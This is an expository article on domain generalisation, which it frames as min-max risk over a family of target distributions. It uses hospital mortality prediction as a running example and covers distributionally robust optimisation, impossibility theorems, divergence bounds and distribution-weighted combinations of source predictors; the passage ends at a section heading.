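# Domain generalisation as learning for any target in a family of distributions, and its link to distributionally robust learning

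## The learning problem when the target distribution is unknown

Domain generalisation is a machine learning problem in which a learner (an algorithm that turns examples into a predictor) has data from one or more probability distributions and must produce a predictor that performs well on a different distribution, from which it has seen no data. Most of statistical learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that training examples and later test cases come from the same distribution, but in practice they often don't. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), gives the example of an image classifier that learns from sketches, cartoons and paintings and must then label photographs.

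The most common example in the theory comes from medicine. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) describe the "Harvard-Stanford problem", in which a diagnostic tool from one hospital can make more errors at another hospital than that hospital's own tool does. The reasons range from the chemicals a laboratory uses to the diets and genes of the local population. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* compared models from three Dutch hospitals by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the bad outcome above a random patient without it, so that guessing scores 50%. On patients of the Amsterdam University Medical Center, the hospital's own model scored 76.5%. Models from the other two hospitals scored 69.7% and 70.5%, and a model that used data from both scored 71.1%. The drop was smaller at one of the other hospitals, where an outside model came within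 half a point of the local one.

### Domains, risk and hypothesis classes

Suppose researchers want to predict from a patient's age, vital signs and lab results whether the patient will die in intensive care. The measurements are $x$ and the outcome is $y$, which is 1 for death and 0 for survival. A *domain* is a probability distribution over pairs $(x,y)$, and each hospital is one domain. Hospitals can differ in which patients they admit, in how often patients with the same measurements die, or in both. The hospitals that supply training records are the *sources*, $P_1,\dots,P_k$. The hospital where doctors will use the predictor is the *target*, $Q$. Researchers normally assume that all the hospitals record the same measurements and outcome, so only the distribution changes. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* makes this assumption explicitly for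 its source and target hospitals.

A *loss* $\ell(h(x),y)$ measures how bad the prediction $h(x)$ is for one patient. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For predictors that output probabilities, a common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 90% survival has a loss of about 0.1 if the patient lives and 2.3 if the patient dies.

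The *risk* of a predictor on a domain is its expected loss there:

$$R_Q(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(h(x),y)].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the error rate, so a predictor that is wrong about 12 of every 100 patients at one hospital has risk 0.12 there. Its risk may well be different at another hospital.

The learner chooses $h$ from a *hypothesis class* $H$. One small class contains the rule "predict death if the blood lactate level exceeds $t$" for every threshold $t$. Theorists usually measure the richness of a class by its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The lactate rules can label a single patient either way, but no threshold flags a patient with a level of 2 without also flagging one with a level of 5, so the VC dimension is 1. If the rules may flag any interval of lactate levels, they can produce all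 four labellings of two patients but not all eight of three, because no interval includes the lowest and highest levels without the middle one. The VC dimension is then 2. Richer classes need more data. To estimate the error of every rule in a class of VC dimension $d$ at one hospital to within $\varepsilon$, a learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ patients, plus some more for high confidence.

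*Pooled training*, which the literature also calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, puts all the source records in one pile and picks the predictor with the smallest average loss. If hospital $k$ supplies $m_k$ of the $m$ records, pooled training minimises

$$\sum_{k}\frac{m_k}{m}\,\widehat{R}_{P_k}(h),$$

where $\widehat{R}_{P_k}(h)$ is the average loss on that hospital's records. A hospital with 9,000 records therefore counts nine times as much as a hospital with 1,000. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, ask why anyone should expect the target to have those proportions. Their setting is federated learning, in which one central model learns from data on many people's phones. How much a phone contributes depends on such things as whether it is charging and online, so the weights $m_k/m$ may have little to do with who will use the finished model.

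### The worst-case objective

The usual way to make the problem precise is to name a set $U$ of distributions from which the target may come, the *target family*, and then to look for a predictor that attains

$$\min_{h\in H}\;\max_{Q\in U}\;R_Q(h).$$

The inner part of the formula is the *worst-case risk* of a predictor $h$, which is its risk on the member of $U$ where it does worst. The outer part minimises this worst-case risk over predictors. If the minimum is $v$, the chosen predictor has risk at most $v$ on any target in $U$. The learner does not have to assume that some members of $U$ are more likely than others. The guarantee does not cover targets outside $U$.

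Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, takes worst-case risk as the measure of how well a predictor generalises and traces the idea to Abraham Wald's work of 1945. Operations researchers have the same formula under the name *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it as

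$$\inf_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\;\sup_{\mathbb{P}\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell(x,Z)].$$

Here $x$ is any decision, $Z$ is whatever the decision-maker is uncertain about, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the "ambiguity set". For a learner, the decision is the predictor, $Z$ is a labelled patient, and the ambiguity set is the target family. The symbols inf and sup replace min and max because a best decision or worst distribution may not exist. According to the survey, Herbert Scarf is usually considered the pioneer of this approach. In 1958 he studied a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand, so the ambiguity set contains all demand distributions with that mean and variance.

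Kuhn and colleagues place DRO between two older approaches. Stochastic programming assumes a single known distribution. The family $U$ then has one member, so the maximum disappears and the problem reduces to ordinary risk minimisation. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome, which can make its decisions too cautious to be useful.

A learner cannot compute the inner maximum directly, because it has samples only from the sources and none from the rest of $U$. An obvious substitute is to minimise the largest of the sources' average losses. Arjovsky distinguishes this method from the goal of low worst-case risk over $U$, which the method does not always achieve. More patients per hospital will close the gap between the records and the source distributions, but no number of patients from the source hospitals will close the gap between the sources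 and the target without an assumption about how the target relates to the sources.

### Two predictors

A toy example in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) shows that pooled training and the worst-case objective can favour different predictors. The class contains two predictors. The first errs on 30% of cases in every domain. The second makes no errors in half of the domains and errs on 50% of cases in the rest, which is no better than random guessing.

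| | Error in one half of the domains | Error in the other half | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First predictor | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Second predictor | 0% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

With equal amounts of data from each domain, pooled training selects the second predictor, because its average risk is 25% and the first predictor's is 30%. The worst-case objective selects the first, because its highest risk in any domain is 30% and the second predictor's is 50%. More data would not make the two methods agree, since the table already gives the true risks.

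The pooled choice also depends on how many records each hospital contributes. Let $p$ be the share of the pooled data that comes from domains where the second predictor fails. The second predictor's average error is $0.5p$, which is below the first predictor's 0.3 when $p$ is below 0.6. When $p$ rises above 0.6, pooled training switches to the first predictor, even though the hospitals themselves have not changed. The worst-case choice is the same for every $p$ above zero, as long as each source has enough records to estimate its error rates.

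Pooled training can still be the right choice. A health ministry that will install the tool in every hospital, and wants the fewest errors in total, should prefer an average error of 25% to one of 30% if the hospitals are of similar size. A single rural clinic that cannot tell which half it belongs to may have the opposite preference. Dwork, Hu and Shao want a guarantee that holds for the clinic, and they point out that an average can hide large failures. A predictor that is perfect in three quarters of the domains and wrong about every case in the remaining quarter also averages 25%. Arjovsky concedes that the maximum error has a weakness too. A hospital whose outcomes are hard for any model to predict can dominate it, so two predictors that tie there get the same score even if one is much better everywhere else.

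### The target family is the assumption

The learner's only assumption about the target is that it belongs to $U$. Enlarging $U$ raises each predictor's worst-case risk or leaves it unchanged, so a larger family gives a guarantee that covers more targets but is weaker. If $U$ contains all distributions, the guarantee is vacuous. Arjovsky similarly argues that if an assumption is too strong, real problems will not satisfy it even approximately, and if it is too weak, no algorithm can use it. Requiring $U$ to contain the sources is also not enough, because $U$ may contain unrelated distributions as well.

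Researchers have taken five main positions on what the learner may assume. In terms of hospitals they are roughly these:

- The target is a mixture of the sources. The new hospital's patients are a blend of the patients at the known hospitals, in unknown proportions.
- The target lies within a stated distance of the training distribution, by some numerical measure of how far two distributions differ.
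- The target shares a mechanism or a symmetry with the sources. Some measurements might bear the same relation to death in every hospital, for instance, while other correlations come and go.
- The sources and the target are random draws from one population of domains, as when the known hospitals are a random sample of a country's hospitals.
- Nothing relates the target to the sources. Here it is the benchmark that has to give way. *Rural Readiness* asks only that the learner do about as well on the target as the worst predictor in $H$ that has low error on every source.

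One can also keep the family of distributions but replace the maximum risk over it with a less strict criterion. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization (2022)* puts a probability distribution over the domains and defines the goal as a predictor whose risk stays below some level with high probability, which allows it to do badly on a few domains.

### Two meanings of "agnostic"

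The word *agnostic* has two senses in this literature, which are easily confused. The older one comes from learning theory. In the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, some function in a known class labels every example correctly, and the learner has to approximate it. Theorists call such a problem *realizable*. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie set out to drop that assumption in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994), and chose the word because its root means "not known". Without the assumption, a learner cannot guarantee a low error, but it can guarantee an error within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best predictor in some comparison class, which they call the touchstone class. For example, two patients with identical lab results may have different outcomes, so even the best lactate rule at a hospital may err on 12% of patients. If $\varepsilon$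 is one percentage point, an agnostic learner must then find a rule that errs on at most 13%. The learner is still trained and evaluated on the same distribution.

Mohri and colleagues use "agnostic" to mean that the learner does not know the target distribution $Q$, only that it is some mixture of the source distributions. They define the "agnostic loss" of a predictor as its largest expected loss over the mixtures they allow.

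Either kind of ignorance can occur without the other. A single hospital that builds a tool for its own future patients faces only the first kind. A learner who did not know which hospital would use the tool would face only the second kind if one rule in $H$ predicted every patient correctly at every hospital. Results on domain generalisation often allow for both. Dwork, Hu and Shao, for instance, suppose that $H$ contains a *universal predictor*, which has acceptably low error on every domain, and they give 30% as an example of an acceptably low error.

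The terminology in the older papers can also mislead readers. Kearns and colleagues use "target function" for the rule that generates the labels and "domain" for the set of possible inputs.

### Neighbouring problems

In *domain adaptation* the learner has some data from the target while it trains. Wang and colleagues use this access to distinguish it from domain generalisation, where the learner cannot access the target until training is over. The two-predictor example shows how much access can help. Ten labelled patients from the target hospital would nearly always settle which half it belongs to, because in the bad half the second predictor has only about one chance in a thousand of getting all ten right. The hospital could then use the second predictor if it is in the good half and the first if it is not. The average error over hospitals would fall to about 15%, with a worst case of roughly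 30%. Ten patients are enough here because there are only two predictors to choose between, but a rich hypothesis class needs far more target data.

The other neighbouring problem is called *multi-distribution learning* or *collaborative learning*. For example, several hospitals build one predictor together, and each will use it on its own patients. The objective has the same min-max form, with $U$ equal to the list of sources, so the learner can draw examples from every distribution on which it will have to perform. The remaining question is how many examples it needs. *Rural Readiness* distinguishes its own problem from this one because its predictor has to serve a hospital that contributed no records.

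## Why no learner can do well on every possible target

If the target can be any distribution, every learner does badly on some target, no matter how many source records it has. Two targets are enough to prove this.

### Two targets and one set of records

Suppose that the source hospitals treat only adults and the target is a children's hospital. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that age group and lactate level fully determine who dies. Here are two possible labelling rules:

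- Under rule $f$, patients of any age die if their lactate level is above 4.
- Under rule $g$, adults die if their level is above 4, and children die if it is above 2.

The rules $f$ and $g$ agree on every adult but differ on a region $B$, the children with levels between 2 and 4, who make up 30% of the target's patients. Let $Q_f$ and $Q_g$ be two targets with the same patients, whose outcomes follow $f$ in $Q_f$ and $g$ in $Q_g$.

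1. All source patients are adults, so the source records are the same whether $f$ or $g$ is true.
2. The learner therefore outputs the same predictor $h$ in both cases.
3. For each child in $B$, one rule gives death and the other survival, so $h$ is wrong under exactly one of them.
4. Adding up over $B$ gives

$$R_{Q_f}(h)+R_{Q_g}(h)\;\ge\;Q(B)=0.30,$$

where $Q(B)$ is the share of target patients in $B$. At least one of the two risks is therefore 15% or more.

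A learner that outputs $f$ has an error of 0% on $Q_f$ and 30% on $Q_g$. If it instead tosses a coin for each child in $B$, its expected error is 15% on both, and no method can get the larger of the two expected errors below 15%.

Another million adult records would not help, because none of them describes a child. Having a few children among the source patients may not help much either. If one source patient in 100,000 falls in $B$, a sample of 10,000 records will contain no patients from $B$ about 90% of the time.

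Very few hypothesis classes escape this argument. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for any class of at least three rules on a countably infinite set of inputs, and any target that gives every input positive probability, there is a source distribution and an error level $\varepsilon>0$ for which every learner fails at every sample size: under some rule in the class, its target error exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at least one half. With yes-or-no labels, at least two of any three rules agree at each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. The two-target argument then applies to a source restricted to those inputs. The class needs at least three rules because two rules might disagree everywhere, and then one labelled patient would show which is true.

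*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) has a lemma to the same effect. In regions where the target has data and the source has none, one can set the probability of a label to any constant between 0 and 1 without changing the source distribution. Researchers in other fields usually exclude such regions by assumption, which they call positivity in causal inference and overlap in importance sampling.

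Overlap is not enough if the labelling rule may change between hospitals. Suppose the target treats the same kinds of adults as the sources, but its rule may reverse every outcome. Then $B$ contains every patient, and every predictor is wrong in at least 50% of cases on at least one of the two targets.

Knowing the target's inputs exactly does not help either. If the children's hospital supplied every age and lactate reading but no outcomes, the learner could calculate that 30% of the hospital's patients are in $B$, but it could not determine their outcomes or even its own error rate at the hospital. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that source records plus target inputs determine the target error of every predictor only if they allow exactly one labelling rule for the target.

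### A bound on the target error

These results show what can go wrong when nothing connects the source and the target. The best-known positive result measures the connection. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every predictor $h$ in a class $H$ satisfies

$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)+\lambda ,$$

where $P$ is the source and $Q$ the target. The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ compares only the inputs:

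$$d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_{P}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_{Q}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big| .$$

Any two predictors in $H$ disagree on some share of the patients at each hospital. Half the divergence is the largest gap between the two hospitals' shares, over all pairs of predictors. The last term, $\lambda=\min_{h\in H}[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)]$, is the smallest combined error that a single predictor in $H$ can have on the two hospitals.

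The proof is a chain of three inequalities. Let $h^*$ be the best joint predictor. When $h$ is wrong about a target patient, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$R_Q(h)\le R_Q(h^*)+\Pr_Q[h\ne h^*].$$

The probability that $h$ and $h^*$ disagree differs between source and target by at most $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)$. Whenever they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so $\Pr_P[h\ne h^*]\le R_P(h)+R_P(h^*)$ on the source. The source and target errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$, which gives the bound.

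In the children's hospital example, suppose $H$ contains only $f$ and $g$ and the learner outputs $f$, which has source error 0. The two rules agree on every adult and disagree on 30% of the children, so the divergence term is 30%. The true rule makes no errors at either hospital, so $\lambda=0$. The bound is therefore 30%, which is exactly the target error of $f$ if $g$ is true. If $H$ contains only $f$, no two predictors can disagree, so the divergence is 0. But $\lambda$ is then 0 if $f$ is true and 30% if $g$ is true, and the learner cannot tell which rule is true.

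A learner can estimate the source error from source records. If it has inputs from both hospitals, even without outcomes, it can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to predict which hospital a patient comes from. The classifier must separate the patients on whom two rules in $H$ disagree from those on whom they agree, with either group labelled "target". If the best such classifier is right for a fraction $a$ of an even mix of patients from the two hospitals, the divergence term is $2a-1$. In the example with both rules, the best classifier labels every child in $B$ "target" and everyone else "source". It is right for all the adults and 30% of the children, so $a=0.65$ and the term is again 30%.

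The estimate needs a lot of data. For a class of VC dimension 1 and 95% confidence, the theorem adds about 19 percentage points for sampling error when there are 10,000 patients from each hospital, and about 2 points when there are a million. Finding the best classifier is also computationally intractable for most classes, so researchers approximate it.

The joint error $\lambda$, however, depends on the target's outcomes. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) calls this kind of term "non-estimable" without target labels. Other versions of the bound have the same problem. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh extended the divergence to other losses in 2009, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes cases where their bound is tighter, but it also contains a term that depends on the best predictor for the target. In domain generalisation the learner has no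 target inputs either, so it can estimate only one of the three terms.

A learner can shrink the divergence by changing how the data represent each patient, but this may not lower the bound. Suppose the learner deletes age from the records, and lactate levels have the same distribution at both hospitals. The divergence falls to 0. But if $g$ is true, adults with a level of 3 survive and children with the same level die, so no single lactate threshold is right for both. The best joint error $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 30%, and the bound does not change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that aligning the inputs cannot help if no shared classifier does well on both domains.

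### Which pairs of assumptions suffice

An upper bound does not rule out a better learner that needs only a small divergence or only a small joint error. Many researchers hoped that one of these conditions would be enough under *covariate shift*, the assumption that patients with the same measurements have the same probability of each outcome at both hospitals, so that only the mix of patients changes.

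Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) settled the question for learners with labelled source data and unlabelled target data in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They call a set of assumptions sufficient if, for any chosen $\varepsilon$ and confidence level, one learner can get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest target error in $H$ with that confidence, using sample sizes that work for every source and target that meet the assumptions.

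| Assumptions | Sufficient? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small joint error $\lambda$ | Yes, by the bound above |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Covariate shift and small joint error $\lambda$ | No |

Suppose that covariate shift holds and that either the divergence or the joint error must be small. However small it has to be, there are source data and target inputs for which every learner can fail at every sample size, because some labelling rule meets both assumptions and still gives the learner a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. With small divergence, this is true for any class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. With small joint error, it is true for a narrower range of classes, which includes the lactate thresholds.

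Both proofs interleave the source and target inputs. Suppose the source hospital's machine gives only readings with an odd last digit, and the target's machine only readings with an even one, with 1,000 equally common readings of each kind. Two lactate thresholds disagree on an interval of readings, and any interval contains almost equal numbers of odd and even readings, so the divergence term is at most 0.1%. Covariate shift holds because no reading occurs at both hospitals. All the source patients survive. At the target, either all patients survive or all die, and the learner cannot tell which, so its errors in the two cases add up to 100%. Yet in each case $H$ contains a rule that makes no errors at the target. The problem is the joint error, which is close to 100% if the target's patients all die.

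The second construction instead keeps the joint error small by applying the same method to a small part of the source data. At the source, patients die only if their lactate level is between the 97th and 99th percentiles. The target treats only patients above the 99th percentile, whose readings are even where the source's are odd, and they again either all survive or all die. If they survive, the rule "nobody dies" makes no errors at the target and is wrong for 2% of source patients. If they die, the rule "death above the 97th percentile" makes no errors at the target and is wrong for 1% of source patients. The joint error is therefore at most 2% in both cases, but the learner's target error is still at least 50% in one of them.

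The same example shows that *reweighting*, a popular method that gives more weight to source patients who resemble the target's, can increase error as well as reduce it. Ordinary training on the source picks "death above the 97th percentile", because that rule is wrong for 1% of source patients and "nobody dies" is wrong for 2%. Reweighting concentrates on the survivors in the top 1% and picks "nobody dies". The learner has the same data whether the target's patients survive or die, but reweighting cuts the error on them from 100% to 0 if they survive and raises it from 0 to 100% if they die.

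Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that the problem in the artificial example of odd and even digits also arises in realistic settings. When patient records contain many measurements, hardly any two patients have identical values. Almost any pattern of outcomes in the two samples is then compatible with covariate shift, so the assumption rules out very little.

A stronger version of the assumption works in some cases. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, requires every kind of patient to be at least $C$ times as common at the source as at the target, for some $C>0$. Under a shared labelling rule, this gives $R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)/C$. With $C=0.1$, a source error of 0.5% guarantees a target error of at most 5%. If the learner knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains a perfect rule for the source, it can make the source error, and hence the target error, arbitrarily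 small without target data. But if the best available source error is 12%, the bound is 120%, which guarantees nothing.

It also matters which hospital the known class fits. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) studies a learner that knows a class with a perfect rule for the target instead of the source. Even when the two hospitals share a labelling rule, $C$ is at least one half and the class has VC dimension 1, the number of records the learner needs can grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For 40 yes-or-no measurements, an error of 10% and a confidence of 90%, the lower bound is about 800,000 source and target records in total.

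### A hierarchy of domains

Yang and colleagues study a setting without sampling, so unlucky samples cannot add to the difficulty, as they might in the probabilistic results so far. They define a *hierarchy* as a growing sequence of finite sets of inputs, $X_1\subset X_2\subset\cdots$, which together cover a countably infinite input space. At level $n$ the learner sees the correct label of every input in $X_n$. It must then output a rule that gives the correct label for every input in the whole space. In one of their main examples, $X_n$ contains all strings of length up to $n$, and the learner has to work out the rule for longer strings.

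How many levels are enough depends on what the learner may know when it fixes the number:

| The sufficient level may depend on | Possible when |
|---|---|
| The true rule and the hierarchy | $H$ is countable |
| The hierarchy, but not the true rule | $H$ is finite |
| The true rule, but not the hierarchy | Never, if $H$ has more than two rules |
| Neither | Never, if $H$ has more than two rules |

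The result for finite classes has a short proof. If level $N$ is enough for every rule in $H$, no two rules can agree on all of $X_N$, because the learner would get the same labels under both and could output only one of them. A finite set of inputs has finitely many labellings (20 inputs have $2^{20}$, about a million) and can separate at most that many rules, so $H$ must be finite. Conversely, if $H$ is finite, any two different rules in it disagree on some input, which appears at some level. The highest of these levels over all pairs of rules is enough for the whole class.

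For a countable class, the learner lists the rules and always outputs the first one that fits the labels so far. Every wrong rule listed before the true one eventually fails to fit a label, so the learner settles on the true rule, but it may never know that it has. Suppose a class contains the rule "every label is 0" and, for each input, a rule that gives the label 1 to that input alone. If "every label is 0" is true and comes first in the list, the learner is right from the start, but at every level infinitely many other rules still fit.

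The proofs of the table's "never" entries use the same adversary as before. For any class of more than two rules and any number $M$, some hierarchy begins with $M$ inputs on which two of the rules agree. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee applies to a specific pair of hypothesis class and hierarchy, so a proof about longer strings does not automatically carry over to harder theorems, for example.

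The finite-class condition depends on the demanding goal of exact recovery. If the learner only needs a small error under a fixed distribution, any rule that fits the labels so far will eventually do, because the unseen inputs have less and less probability. This works for every class once the hierarchy is known, but no single number of levels works for all hierarchies. For any number chosen, there can be a hierarchy in which the inputs that distinguish two rules appear only at later levels.

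More sources do not automatically solve the problem either. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) considers a learner with data from many sources, some much more useful than others. Pooling the good sources would let it learn quickly, but no algorithm given only the data can always match the best achievable rate, even with arbitrarily many examples per source.

### What a guarantee has to assume

Restricting the target family can avoid this problem. If children with lactate levels between 2 and 4 make up at most 4% of the patients at each hospital in $U$, a learner that outputs $f$ errs on at most 4% of cases, whichever of the two rules is true. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a statistical example. The usual argument that performance carries over to new domains fails without restrictions on the domains. Given enough training domains, it holds for linear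 predictors if the inputs with each label have a Gaussian distribution in every domain.

Another option is to restrict the labelling rule. If the same lactate threshold applies at every age, $g$ is impossible and the adult records are enough to learn $f$. In the string hierarchy, suppose a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can compute the true rule with at most $q$ states. Yang and colleagues report a known result that the labels of all strings up to length $2q-2$ (18 for 10 states) then determine the rule for every longer string.

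The remaining option is to use a weaker benchmark, such as the one Dwork and colleagues use. A 30% error at the children's hospital would then be acceptable if $g$ were true and the learner had chosen $f$, because $f$ also fits the sources.

The source records alone cannot justify the first two kinds of restriction. Since $f$ and $g$ fit the adult records equally well, the justification for a single threshold has to come from other knowledge, such as what doctors know about lactate in children.

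## If the target is a mixture of the sources

Suppose that the target hospital's patients are a blend of the patients at the source hospitals, in unknown proportions. The target family then contains every distribution of the form

$$Q_\lambda=\lambda_1P_1+\dots+\lambda_kP_k,$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are at least 0 and add up to 1. The sources themselves may differ in any way. One may treat only adults and another only children, and patients with the same lab results may die at one hospital and survive at another.

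The impossibility proofs don't apply if the target is a mixture of the sources. They need a group of target patients whose outcomes can't be determined from the source records, but every patient in a mixture comes from one of the sources. Only the proportions are unknown, though they can still matter a lot. In an example from Mohri and colleagues, 70% of people who own an expensive phone are technical users, compared with only 5% of people who own a cheaper one. If most training data come from the expensive phone, pooled training produces a model for technical users, even if most future users own the cheaper phone.

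### From infinitely many mixtures to k sources

The family contains infinitely many targets, but the learner only has to worry about $k$ of them. A predictor's risk on a mixture is the weighted average of its risks on the sources:

$$R_{Q_\lambda}(h)=\sum_i\lambda_iR_{P_i}(h)\;\le\;\max_i R_{P_i}(h).$$

For example, suppose a predictor errs on 8%, 12% and 20% of patients at three hospitals. If half of the target's patients resemble those at the first hospital and a quarter resemble those at each of the others, the predictor's error on the target is 12%. The error is at most 20% for any mixture, and it reaches 20% when all of the target's patients resemble those at the third hospital.

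Minimising the worst-case risk over all mixtures is therefore the same as minimising the largest source risk. If $H$ has finite VC dimension, a learner with enough source records can get arbitrarily close to the lowest worst-case risk in $H$. For other target families, minimising the largest source risk is only a substitute for minimising the worst-case risk over the family, as Arjovsky warns.

### Combining predictors that already exist

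*Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) posed the oldest version of the problem. The learner has a predictor $h_i$ from each source, with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on that source, and knows how common each input is at each source, but has no labelled records. One reason for studying this case was that speech researchers often keep a trained model but not the hundreds of gigabytes of recordings it was trained on. For hospitals, the reason to share only a model would be privacy.

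An obvious approach is to take a fixed average of the predictors, but this can fail badly. Suppose that every patient at hospital A has a high lactate level and dies, and every patient at hospital B has a low level and survives. A's predictor gives everyone a 100% chance of death and B's gives everyone 0%, so each is perfect at its own hospital. An average with weight $z$ on A's predictor gives every patient the same chance of death, $z$. On an equal blend of the two hospitals its mean absolute error is

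$$\tfrac12(1-z)+\tfrac12z=\tfrac12,$$

whatever $z$ is. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, prove a similar result for cross-entropy. With $k$ sources of this kind, every fixed average has a loss of at least $\log k$ on some source, which is 2.3 for ten sources.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh propose a *distribution-weighted combination* instead:

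$$h_z(x)=\sum_i\frac{z_iP_i(x)}{\sum_j z_jP_j(x)}\;h_i(x),$$

where $P_i(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ at source $i$. The weight on $h_i$ is the chance that a patient with measurements $x$ comes from hospital $i$, if the hospitals contribute patients in the proportions $z$. In the example, a patient with a high lactate level can only come from A, so the combination uses A's predictor for that patient and makes no errors.

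If the learner knew the target's proportions $\lambda$, it could set $z=\lambda$. When all the sources share a labelling rule $f$ and the loss is convex, the loss on the target is then at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\sum_x Q_\lambda(x)\,\ell(h_\lambda(x),f(x))\;\le\;\sum_x\sum_i\lambda_iP_i(x)\,\ell(h_i(x),f(x))=\sum_i\lambda_iR_{P_i}(h_i)\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

The first step holds because the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses. The denominator in $h_\lambda(x)$ is $Q_\lambda(x)$, so it cancels.

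When the proportions are unknown, the learner could try equal weights, which give a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on an equal mixture of the sources. But each source makes up only $1/k$ of that mixture, so the loss on one source could be as high as $k\varepsilon$. With ten predictors that each have a 5% loss, this bound is 50%.

A small example shows how equal weights can fail. Hospital 1 has only patients of type $a$, who all survive. At hospital 2, 10% of patients are of type $a$ and the rest are of type $b$. The first hospital's predictor predicts a 10% chance of death for type $a$. The second hospital's predictor predicts a 100% chance for type $a$ but is perfect on type $b$. Each predictor has a mean error of 10% at its own hospital. With equal weights, the combination predicts an 18% chance of death for type $a$, so its error at hospital 1 is 18%. If hospital 1 gets nearly all the weight,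 the errors are about 10% at hospital 1 and 1% at hospital 2, so no mixture of the two hospitals has an error much above 10%.

### Why one combination covers every mixture

The main theorem in the 2008 paper is that, for any $\delta>0$, there is a single choice of weights $z$ for which the combination has a loss of at most $\varepsilon+\delta$ on every mixture of the sources. The proof is a search for weights that keep the loss on every source at or below the weighted average of these losses.

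1. Start with any weights $z$ and compute the loss $L_i$ of $h_z$ on each source.
2. Multiply each weight $z_i$ by $L_i$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Sources with an above-average loss gain weight.
3. This step maps the set of possible weights continuously into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that some $z$ stays exactly where it is.
4. A weight above zero can only stay the same if $L_i$ equals the weighted average $\sum_jz_jL_j$.
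5. That average is the loss of $h_z$ on the mixture with proportions $z$, which is at most $\varepsilon$ by the argument for known proportions. Every source therefore has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, and so does every mixture.

The full proof adds small constants to keep the weights above zero and the map continuous, and these account for the extra $\delta$. Steps 1 to 4 also work for fixed averages, but step 5 does not, because a fixed average can have a large loss even on the mixture that matches its weights.

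The right $z$ depends on the labelling rule, because the losses depend on that rule. If the learner has no labels for choosing $z$, the guarantee weakens to a loss of at most about $3\varepsilon$, but one $z$ then works for every labelling rule under which each source predictor has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on its own source.

Brouwer's theorem also gives no method for finding the weights. Hoffman and colleagues gave the first algorithm, which minimises the largest gap between a source's loss and the weighted average loss. The gap is not a convex function of $z$, but it can be written as one convex function minus another. At each step, the algorithm replaces the subtracted function with its tangent and solves the resulting convex problem. It can get stuck in a local minimum, but the theorem implies that the smallest possible gap is essentially zero, so users can check whether it has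 succeeded.

They tested the method on three collections of digit images: house numbers from Google Street View and two sets of handwritten digits. They trained one network on each collection and chose $z$ using 200 labelled images per collection. The test sets were the three collections and all their combinations. Average accuracy was 94.7% for the distribution-weighted combination and 84.0% for an average with fixed, equal weights. A single network trained on all the images scored 94.6%, so the distribution-weighted combination did as well without changing the original networks.

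The method requires knowing how common each input is at each source, which is hard to estimate when a record contains many measurements. *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) avoids this estimate by training a classifier to predict which source an input comes from. If the classifier is trained on equally many inputs from each source, Bayes' rule turns its probabilities into the ratios in the formula. This requires inputs from every hospital but no outcomes. In the paper's experiments, the new version beat the older one on every task and needed fewer samples.

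### When the sources disagree about the labels

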